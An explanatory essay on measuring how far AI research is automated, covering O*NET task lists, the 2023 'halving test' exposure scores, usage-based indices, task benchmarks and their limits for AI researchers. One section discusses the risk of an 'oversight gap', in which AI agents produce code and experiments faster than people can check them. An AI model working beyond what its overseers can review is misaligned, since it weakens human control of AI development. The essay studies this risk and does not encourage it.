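# Using occupational task taxonomies to track the automation of AI research

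## What is being tracked when people track the automation of AI research?

The automation of AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems. "AI research" here covers all the research and development behind a new model, including engineering, running experiments and deciding what to try. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include OpenAI and Anthropic, already give much of this work to their own models. It is hard to establish how much they give and how this affects the pace of progress. One method comes from labour economics, where researchers measure how far AI reaches into an occupation by splitting it into tasks and scoring each one. They usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, later published a purpose-made list of more than sixty AI research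 tasks in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

### From a hunch to a result

Two overlapping jobs account for most of the work at a frontier company, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

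In a small hypothetical project, a researcher notices that a model that handles short sums well makes mistakes in long calculations. She can think of two explanations. The training data may contain too few long worked examples, or the training may reward correct final answers so heavily that the model never learns to check its steps. She has enough computing time this month to test only one explanation properly, and she picks the shortage of examples, partly because a similar fix helped in an earlier project. She plans to train two small models the same way, except that one also sees extra worked calculations, and then test both on problems that neither has seen.

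An engineer writes the program that generates the extra examples, finds that a tenth of them contain wrong answers, and fixes the program. The training runs take a week on shared chips. On the third day one becomes unstable, and somebody has to decide whether to restart it from a saved copy. When the results come in, the model trained with the extra examples scores higher, but half of the gain turns out to come from test problems that closely resemble those examples. The researcher runs another check and writes a memo recommending a larger trial. Her research lead then decides whether to allocate chips to it.

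*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research cycle into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take part in every stage, and its role can range from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole cycle. It is currently strongest in the middle stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

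That judgement is a large part of research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort before the outcome is known. The researcher in the example used it when she chose between two explanations and when she distrusted a good score. Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to carry a project through days or weeks of work without human correction. An AI system with this ability could have taken the same project from design to memo, handling the faulty examples and the unstable run itself.

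A system can have considerable autonomy without anyone having tested its taste. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, working a total of 800 hours across parallel agents. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

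### Four quantities that share a name

Someone who claims that AI has "automated" part of this work may have any of four quantities in mind.

Exposure, or capability, is what AI could do. A task has high exposure if AI could substantially speed it up, whether or not anybody has tried using AI for it.

Use means what people actually turn to AI for, and it can be concentrated in a few tasks even when a model is able to help with thousands. In its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by work task, Anthropic found more than 3,000 distinct tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations.

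The automation level is how much of a task AI does without people. Epoch AI rates it from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Having a chatbot polish a memo would rate about 1, while handing over a whole debugging job in a single request would rate about 4, though both count as using AI.

Research acceleration is the factor by which the overall pace of AI progress rises, taking into account labour, computing power and other inputs. People often confuse it with researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher produces in a given time. Uplift contributes to acceleration, but the resulting acceleration is smaller than the uplift, because a researcher who prepares twice as many experiments may still have to wait for the same chips. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more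 productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how much these measures can differ within a single company. Anthropic reports that in May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In September, the company said Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

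The estimate of acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about four fifths of the current acceleration. All these numbers can be right, but a reader who took the share of code as a measure of how close Anthropic is to automating its research would be badly misled.

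Suppose a team's project takes 30 working days. The team spends ten of those days on ten one-day tasks. Nine are jobs such as writing code, cleaning data and plotting results, and the tenth is deciding which training runs to start. The team spends the other 20 days waiting for the runs to finish.

| Quantity | Value for this team | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 90% of tasks | AI could halve the time for every task except deciding which runs to start |
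| Use | 60% of tasks | The team has taken AI up for six of the nine |
| Automation level | 4 on 20% of tasks | On two of the six, AI works from a brief and a person approves the output |
| Research acceleration | 1.11 | Six days of work shrink to three, so the project takes 27 days |

Even if AI did all nine exposed tasks instantly, the project would still take 21 days, and the pace would rise by a factor of 1.43. If AI instead became good at the tenth task and could identify half of the runs as not worth starting, that alone would save ten days, more than doing the other nine tasks instantly would save. A count that weights every task equally would not show this difference. The calculation assumes that the team has one project at a time and cannot get more chips. A team without those limits would gain more from faster coding.

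Automation can also increase for years without AI progress speeding up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation would be needed just to maintain the current pace, if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

### Speed and oversight

People have long been interested in the automation of AI research because it could create a feedback loop. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine more intelligent than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion", since it could design even better machines. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, some participants expected automation to compound into very rapid progress and others expected a plateau, but they broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

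On their account, automating more of the research increases two dangers. First, faster progress leaves researchers, governments and the public less time to notice what new systems can do and to respond. Second, people who do less of the research understand less of it, and so have less control over it. Chan and colleagues call the second danger an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. AI agents widen the gap when they produce code and experiments faster than anyone can check them. They could also narrow it, because their logs are far more complete than any record of human work and because AI can help with the checking. Anthropic already has a mild form of the problem, as human review has become a bottleneck now that there is so much more code.

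The measurements also bear on promises companies have made. Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), it reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", by September 2026. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Outsiders who want to know how close OpenAI is to an automated researcher need a way to measure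 how far those parts of the job have been automated.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct measurements of AI research automation are taken where the research is done. They include staff surveys, records of code and agent sessions, and accounts of how computing power is used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. But only the companies hold such data, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Even METR, which had unusually good access, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other developers.

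Agentic benchmarks score AI systems on tasks that take many steps and involve using tools. One example is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Others are used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Outsiders can repeat these tests, and the scores tend to change early, because a model has to be capable of a task before anyone adopts it for that task.

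A task needs a clear goal before anyone can score it easily. Chan and colleagues point out that real research has ambiguous objectives, longer stretches of work and messier feedback, and that most existing benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so near the ceiling that they no longer show further progress. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, models went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. High scores also don't guarantee competence in a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

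Task lists are based on the job itself, so they can include parts that are hard to score. Epoch AI argues that without such a list, forecasters risk extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. A list lets them see which parts of the work a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't. But it doesn't measure anything until someone rates each task, and the rating may concern exposure, use or automation level.

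### O*NET

The standard list of this kind is the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET. The US Department of Labor sponsors it through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose final version in 1991 covered more than 12,000 occupations using information largely from the 1970s. The first working version of O*NET appeared in 1998 with 1,122 occupations, according to the *Summary Brief ONET* (2020). The current version has 1,016 occupational titles and data on 923 of them.

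Each occupation has a profile that covers skills, knowledge, working conditions and much else. The important part for studying automation is a hierarchy of work, which O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview* describes. The lowest level has more than 19,000 task statements, each specific to an occupation. These link to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which different occupations can share. The levels above have 325 intermediate activities and 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information" and "Thinking Creatively". The shared levels let an economist compare a pharmacist's work with a programmer's. Much of the data comes from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release included new ratings of the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 205 occupations.

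O*NET has no entry for an AI researcher at a frontier company. The closest is probably O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which covers an occupation with about 40,300 US employees in 2024 and lists fifteen task statements. One is "Evaluate project plans and proposals to assess feasibility issues", which corresponds to a detailed activity with nearly the same wording. Others concern budgets, staffing and meetings with vendors. None mentions training a model or running an experiment, though the first statement, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", is broad enough to cover the whole arithmetic project, from the researcher's hunch to her memo. O*NET rates tasks by importance, relevance and frequency but not by exposure to AI, so economists who study exposure have to add that score themselves.

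## How do exposure studies turn a job description into a score?

To score O*NET's tasks for exposure, researchers set a standard that AI must meet, find someone to judge thousands of tasks against it, and combine the judgements into a number for each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) did this for the whole US economy in the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Economists still use its scores, and later researchers usually compare their own measures with them.

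### The halving test

The team used 19,265 task statements and 2,087 detailed work activities from O*NET. For each one, a rater pictured a worker of average expertise with a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI language model of the time. The rater then judged whether the model would cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. There were three main labels:

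- E0 (no exposure): the model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, would halve the time.
- E2 (exposure with added software): the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Raters gave a fourth label, E3, to tasks that would need a system for reading or making images. The team merged these with E2 in the analysis.

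The line between E1 and E2 depended on the limits of models in 2023. Raters assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year, so summarising a short report was E1 and summarising a long one was E2. Other E2 labels required raters to imagine more. In the instructions' example of negotiating a contract, each side could describe its position to a model, which would look for a settlement, though many people would first have to agree to work that way. Prescribing allergy medicine was also E2, even though a doctor would still make the decision.

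Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. Any such threshold discards information. A task that AI shortens by 40% gets the same label as one AI cannot help with, and a task that a chatbot shortens by half gets the same label as one it takes over completely.

### From labels to a score

The team calculated three scores for each occupation. In the formulas, E1 and E2 stand for the share of the occupation's tasks with that label:

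- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Beta, the default, gives half credit to E2 tasks because somebody still has to invest in the software. The August 2023 text uses the name zeta, but other versions use gamma, which also appears as a heading in one of the August text's tables.

O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental. In most of the occupation scores, a core task has twice the weight of a supplemental one. An invented occupation, an event planner with six tasks, shows how the sum works:

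| Task | Type | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write proposals for clients | Core | 0.2 | E1 |
| Compare current venue prices | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Search the firm's old contracts for useful terms | Core | 0.2 | E2 |
| Run the event on the day | Core | 0.2 | E0 |
| Translate invitations | Supplemental | 0.1 | E1 |
| Set out chairs and name cards | Supplemental | 0.1 | E0 |

The planner's alpha is 0.3, her beta 0.5 and her zeta 0.7. The calculation leaves out the hours she spends on each task, so all three scores would stay the same if running events took up half of her year. The team also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found little change overall, though they concede that leaving importance out produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

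### Human raters and GPT-4

Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the work activities and some of the tasks, and the authors labelled the plainly physical activities. The raters knew language models well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. GPT-4 separately labelled every task, using instructions the authors had adjusted to bring its labels closer to the human ones.

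People and GPT-4 gave the same label to 65.6% of tasks. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation was only 0.22. On whether a task had any exposure at all, they agreed 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. People and GPT-4 therefore broadly agreed on which tasks AI could help with, but did little better than chance in agreeing on which ones a chatbot could speed up without further software.

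Slightly rewording GPT-4's instructions also changed its labels for about a quarter of tasks and lowered average exposure across occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. Some of the disagreement cancels out when labels are averaged, and the human and GPT-4 scores for whole occupations agreed well.

Some evidence supports trusting model raters more than this. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, tested GPT on more than 1,000 rating and classification tasks that people had also done. They found it generally indistinguishable from human evaluators, and the results did not depend on the exact prompting strategy. But the attributes they measured, such as how favourable a speech is to innovation, can be judged from the material itself. A task statement contains no comparable evidence about whether unbuilt software would halve a nurse's paperwork, so human and model raters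 both have to guess.

### The results of 2023

The main results reflect what informed people expected of early-2023 language models and the software around them. On the beta score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. A language model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of all tasks. With added software, the share rose to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher, as did jobs that rely on programming and writing. Jobs that rely on science and critical thinking tended to score lower.

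The 2024 journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. Counting current and likely future software raised the figure to just over 46%. Nearly all the jobs in the larger figure were therefore included because of software that was new or did not yet exist.

### Scores from abilities and patents

Other researchers have built scores without estimating time savings. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a review for the centre that develops O*NET, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) examined the methods of 19 studies, 16 of which used O*NET data. The review covers two of the best-known alternatives to the halving test.

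The computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors start with the 52 human abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations. Crowd workers rated how closely each ability relates to each of ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition and language modelling. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings, and an occupation's score combines the exposures of the abilities it requires. This method avoids having to judge thousands of tasks, and researchers can update the index as particular applications improve. But two occupations that draw on the same abilities get the same score, even if AI already does well at the tasks in one and not at those in the other. Felten and his co-authors also take no position on whether AI will assist workers or replace them.

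The economist Michael Webb scores tasks using patents instead of raters' opinions. His program extracts verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease" or "recognize image", from the titles of AI patents and looks for similar pairs in O*NET's task statements. A task scores high if many AI patents contain pairs like its own. The same method gives separate scores for software and robots. Patents record what inventors thought worth protecting, but a patent can describe something that never worked, and a company may keep a working method secret. The score also depends on vocabulary. Choosing which projects to fund could be a large part of someone's job, yet score low because inventors describe systems for doing it in other words.

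Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with earlier measures. Their scores generally rose with Webb's software and AI scores and fell as his robot score rose. An earlier version of Felten's score showed almost no relation to their scores once they had accounted for the other measures. All of these scores are called exposure to AI or automation, so if two of them conflict, a reader should first check how each was built.

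### Counting what people use AI for

A second approach is to observe how people use AI. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude match samples of real conversations to O*NET tasks, without staff reading the conversations. The January 2026 edition used a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from business customers who connect to Claude through their own software. The most common task in both samples was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6% of the conversations and 10% of the business records. Combining its reports so far, Anthropic found that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations.

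A task counts towards that 49% whether Claude did it well or badly, and whether it fills a worker's day or comes up once a year. The January edition therefore introduced effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. For each task, Anthropic multiplies Claude's success rate by the task's share of working time, and then adds up the results:

effective coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate)

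Suppose people use Claude for two of the event planner's tasks, writing proposals and translating invitations, and it succeeds at each 70% of the time. Task coverage is one third, however much of her week the two tasks fill. Effective coverage is 42% if they fill 60% of her week and 7% if they fill 10%.

The adjustment changes how jobs rank. People had used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of the job, and Claude does it well. Data entry therefore has one of the highest scores. Radiologists also move up, because Claude had high success rates on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and preparing reports. Microbiologists move down. People use Claude for half of their tasks, but not for the laboratory research that takes most of their time.

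Effective coverage measures automation more closely than any exposure score, but it also has weaknesses. Claude judges its own success. Users also choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they avoid those they expect it to fail, the success rate will be too high for the job as a whole. People who ask about a task also may not work in that occupation, and only 46% of Claude.ai use was for work. Teaching tasks were the second largest category, mostly because people wanted help with coursework, but answering a student's homework question does not save a teacher time.

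### Giving models the work

A third approach is to have models do tasks from many occupations and ask experienced people to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. In one published task, the model receives PDF files about a company's prepaid expenses and must produce a spreadsheet that spreads the costs over time. Reviewers then compare the model's file with one made by a professional.

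Early results varied with the type of file. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real world knowledge work*, the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 36% against professionals on spreadsheets and 49% on a mixed group of other formats, but much lower on plain text. The news site suspects that neat formatting won over some reviewers when the content was no better. Newer models have scored steadily higher, but a preference for good layout would inflate their scores too.

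An MIT project covers a broader range of work than GDPval, which studies a few dozen occupations in depth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, July 2026) reports the project's latest results, which cover 6,648 tasks from a pool of more than 10,000 in O*NET. The team first used GPT-4 to pick out tasks for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They then collected up to two examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. People who had done that kind of work rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A rating of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was just good enough to use without editing, an 8 that it matched the work of an average worker, and a 9 that it was better.

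Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The chance of a usable answer fell only from 60% to about 53% when a task was ten times as long, a much gentler decline than in the software tests behind METR's time horizons. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models improved from 60% to above 70% on 90-minute tasks. If that pace continued, they would reach 88% to 97% on most tasks in the sample by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as a fast scenario.

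These are direct tests of performance, and the difference between a 5 and a 7 is roughly the difference between helping a worker and doing the task. But the percentages apply only to tasks that passed GPT-4's screening. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs had the highest success rate, 69%, and legal jobs had the lowest, about 50%. Repair jobs ranked first because the screening had removed their physical work and left tasks like writing up an inspection, not because AI is better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts. For the same reason, success on "60% of tasks" does not mean that AI can do 60% of a job.

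### How much depends on the design

The number of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on how much credit E2 tasks get. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured this by replacing the one half in the beta formula with a range of values. They used both the 2023 labels and new labels that seven AI models produced with an updated rubric. The new rubric assumes a current AI agent that can plan, browse the web and use office software. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

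| Credit for an E2 task | 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 (beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 (zeta) | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels, the count rises more than thirteenfold from top to bottom, although the task labels stay the same. Whether exposure went up or down between the two sets of labels also depends on this choice. The newer raters gave E1 more often than GPT-4 had in 2023, but were much more reluctant to give credit for software that does not exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit such software deserves, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That seems right for a count of workers exposed today, but there is now some evidence for the E2 labels from 2023, since companies have had three years to build the software.

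The information raters receive matters almost as much. The models behind the 2026 column were given recent news and research on each task and facts about the workplace, and they had to identify the most time-consuming part of the task. At half credit, the same models put 69 million workers above the line without that material and 39 million with it. Scores for individual occupations can change even more. In a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues also fitted to data on Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under the 2023 labels to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

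Exposure scores also assume a location. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate the same O*NET tasks for 124 countries, taking local conditions into account and including forms of automation other than AI. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Because the task statements were identical, the difference comes from local conditions such as machinery, digital records and internet access.

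### Does exposure predict automation?

Eloundou and colleagues use exposure as a rough indicator of how much AI could affect work economically, whether it assists workers or displaces them. They do not forecast when anyone will adopt the technology, and they add that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks. The usual objection to exposure scores is that they do not predict which work AI will take over, but Eloundou and colleagues never claimed that they did.

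The objection is a fair warning to people who use the scores. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) cites an analysis of computer and mathematical occupations by Anthropic's economists. By the 2023 ratings, language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks, but actual use of Claude covered 33%. The economists' measure of observed use was related to the US government's projections of job growth and decline, while the theoretical score alone was not. This is only moderate evidence in favour of measuring use, because the projections are forecasts. The measure of use also depends on the exposure ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that it leaves out any task the 2023 raters labelled E0, however often people bring that task to Claude.

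Mouchel and colleagues also tested the 2023 labels on individual tasks. Among tasks labeled as exposed, they compared pairs in which people use Claude for one task and not the other. The labels ranked the used task higher only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So whether an exposed task is labeled E1 or E2 barely helps predict whether people use Claude for it.

Part of the gap between exposure and use comes from obstacles unrelated to a model's ability. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate each piece of work separately for the reasoning it demands, the physical action it requires and the rules that restrict it. They estimate that 40% of US working time faces no serious obstacle of any of the three kinds, while professional standards, the law or the need for a morally responsible human block AI in a further 20%. A single score combines these obstacles, although they change at very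 different speeds. It is also a poor fit for compound tasks. O*NET lists "Diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but a model may be good at the diagnosis and unable to do the repair.

These labels are also limited as a way to track automation over time. A label from 2023 stays the same until somebody rates the task again. Even then, the halving test can't rate a task higher than E1, whether AI saves half the time or does the whole task. The scale of automation levels from 0 to 5 can record that difference.

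Eloundou and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, or whether a list leaves out unstated skills that competent work requires. The event planner's six tasks, for example, do not include noticing during a first meeting that the client cannot afford the event she is describing. If the breakdown misrepresents how people work, Eloundou and colleagues say their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Putka and colleagues similarly draw on research on job performance to argue that task-focused studies may overstate the effect of AI on occupations, because doing a job well also includes adapting to change and supporting the people and organisation around the work. They propose up to 16 indices to capture more of this.

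## What do these scores say about AI researchers?

The halving test can cover AI researchers only through the nearest O*NET occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Four of its fifteen task statements describe something like research: analysing problems that involve hardware and software, using theory to create new technology, designing computers and their software, and turning problems into mathematical models that a computer can solve. Eight concern management, from assigning work to preparing budgets. The other three are consulting people about their computing needs, joining multidisciplinary projects and maintaining networks.

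### The score for research scientists

Singulariki, a website that republishes public data about US occupations, lists the task *Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software* with the 2023 label E1 (direct exposure). It lists the other research-like tasks as E1 too. Three management tasks are labeled E2 (exposure with added software): assigning work, judging whether plans are feasible and running departments.

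The table combines these seven published labels with eight invented ones. The importance ratings come from O*NET's surveys and run from 1 to 5.

| Task | Importance | Label | Origin of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse problems involving hardware and software | 4.2 | E1 | Published |
| Use theory to create or apply new technology | 3.9 | E1 | Published |
| Assign and schedule work | 3.8 | E2 | Published |
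| Maintain and secure networks | 3.7 | E2 | Invented |
| Meet managers and vendors to win cooperation | 3.6 | E0 | Invented |
| Design computers and their software | 3.6 | E1 | Published |
| Turn problems into mathematical models | 3.6 | E1 | Published |
| Judge whether project plans are feasible | 3.5 | E2 | Published |
| Join multidisciplinary projects | 3.4 | E2 | Invented |
| Consult people about computing needs | 3.4 | E2 | Invented |
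| Run departments day to day | 3.3 | E2 | Published |
| Set goals and policies | 3.2 | E1 | Invented |
| Set performance standards | 3.1 | E1 | Invented |
| Help to hire and train staff | 3.0 | E0 | Invented |
| Prepare and monitor budgets | 2.8 | E2 | Invented |

The occupation's overall scores limit what the missing labels can be. Singulariki gives an alpha of 0.4, a beta of 0.6 and a zeta of 0.9, each to one decimal place. If all tasks have equal weight, only one combination fits all three figures: six E1 tasks, seven E2 and two E0. The scores are then:

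- α = 6 / 15 = 0.40
- β = (6 + 0.5 × 7) / 15 = 0.63
- ζ = (6 + 7) / 15 = 0.87

Eloundou and colleagues usually count core tasks double, so the real split may differ slightly. Either way, the 2023 raters thought that language models, with suitable software, could speed up nearly everything on the list. Research scientists rank at the 76th percentile of US occupations on the zeta score, and at the 58th on Microsoft's measure, which is based on how people use its Copilot assistant.

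### Data scientists and software developers

Official statistics probably classify many people who do AI research as something other than research scientists. A research engineer who writes training code could easily be counted as a software developer, and a colleague who assembles datasets and analyses results could be counted as a data scientist. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) expects the number of data scientists to grow by 82,500, or 33.5%, between 2024 and 2034, and the number of software developers by 267,700, or 15.8%. Those projections imply about 246,000 data scientists and 1.7 million software developers in 2024, compared with 40,300 research scientists.

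Data scientists look more exposed than research scientists. Singulariki's *AI exposure across work* places them at the 99th percentile of an index that combines several exposure measures, and research scientists at the 67th. MIT CTL's *AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports that software development is among the fields with significant exposure on a map that Mouchel and Bouquet built from US Labor Department data.

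These scores are weak evidence that AI will take over data science long before research. Abstract reasoning evidently doesn't lower a score, since mathematicians are at the 100th percentile of the same index. Research scientists more likely score lower than data scientists because their occupational profile is full of meetings, staffing and budgets. A frontier company's staff would therefore appear more or less exposed depending on which occupation statisticians assigned them to, even if they did the same work.

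### Tasks as broad as the whole job

Researchers tracking automation need tasks that AI takes over at a reasonably definite time. AI might learn to debug training code one year, design experiments three years later, and choose research questions later still. All three activities fall under one task, analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", so that task would have no single automation date.

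Epoch AI makes the same complaint and points out that O*NET has no finer description. O*NET OnLine lists eighteen "detailed work activities" for this occupation, but they are just as broad. They include "Analyze data to identify or resolve operational problems" and "Manage information technology projects or system activities". Different occupations have to be able to share these activities, which makes it harder to make them narrower.

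Raters can do some of the task splitting themselves. For their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues had each AI model divide a task into two to five concrete subtasks before labelling it, so that the label for the whole task would not be based on one small, easy part. But they still published one label per task, and different raters may divide a vague task statement in different ways.

O*NET could adopt narrower statements, but Epoch AI thinks that is probably too much to expect from a database that has to cover the entire US economy, given how new and rare the job is. In practice, someone else has to write the narrower statements, as Epoch AI has begun to do.

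### A score with no room to rise

All four research-like tasks already had the highest label, E1, in 2023, so later improvements in AI's ability to do research cannot raise their scores.

Almost all the remaining room for beta to rise is in management and support tasks. The one partial exception is judging whether project plans are feasible, which is somewhat like deciding what to try. Beta would rise if AI became better at scheduling work or monitoring budgets, and it would reach 0.87 if all seven E2 tasks moved to E1. But an AI system could design, run and analyse every experiment in the company and leave beta at 0.63.

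The lack of room above "twice as fast" is the most damaging objection to using the 2023 score as a tracker, but also one of the easiest to fix, because it comes from the scale and not from O*NET. Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 would leave room for larger gains. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure offers another solution. As Mouchel and colleagues describe it, a task scores zero unless it has at least 100 work-related uses in the data and the 2023 raters thought AI could help with it. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores when people hand the work over to Claude instead of doing it together. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to this measure scored above zero, so it has plenty of room to rise.

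Ranking occupations against each other does not solve the problem, although it is now official practice. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combine three theoretical measures with two based on AI use. BLS converts each measure to percentile ranks, takes the median rank for each of the two types, and sorts occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". These groups are useful to someone choosing a career, but if AI improved equally at every job, no occupation's rank would change. BLS warns that the categories are relative and do not imply any absolute level of exposure.

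### Time, importance and results

The calculation for research scientists gives budgeting the same weight as inventing new technology. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings instead raises beta only from 0.63 to 0.64 with the labels in the table. Workers rate nearly every task as fairly important, so the highest-rated task gets just one and a half times the weight of the lowest-rated one.

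Weighting tasks by time changes the score more. If the four research-like tasks fill 70% of a scientist's week and the other eleven share the rest equally, beta is 0.85. O*NET does not record hours, but Mouchel and colleagues use estimates of working time derived from its relevance and frequency ratings. These estimates are rough, because a daily task can take five minutes and a monthly one can take a week, but they are better than equal weights. However, they would probably worsen the ceiling effect by shifting weight towards research tasks that already have the top label.

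Neither kind of weight measures how much a task contributes to the result. If the team with the 30-day project weighted tasks by working hours, choosing training runs would get only a tenth of the total weight, even though choosing them better could save more time than automating the other nine tasks.

No survey could supply a permanently correct weight, because the weight depends on how long the runs take, how many chips the team has and how good its choices already are, and it changes when AI speeds up other parts of the project. BLS lists the same limitation for all five of its sources, which treat an occupation as a bundle of independent items and leave out bottlenecks. O*NET's surveys can improve the weights for time, but a score that adds up separate tasks will always leave out this kind of dependence.

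### Old ratings and a changing job

The theoretical measures in BLS's August 2026 categories are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023. Mouchel and colleagues say the 2023 scores are still used partly because the original method wasn't designed to be rerun.

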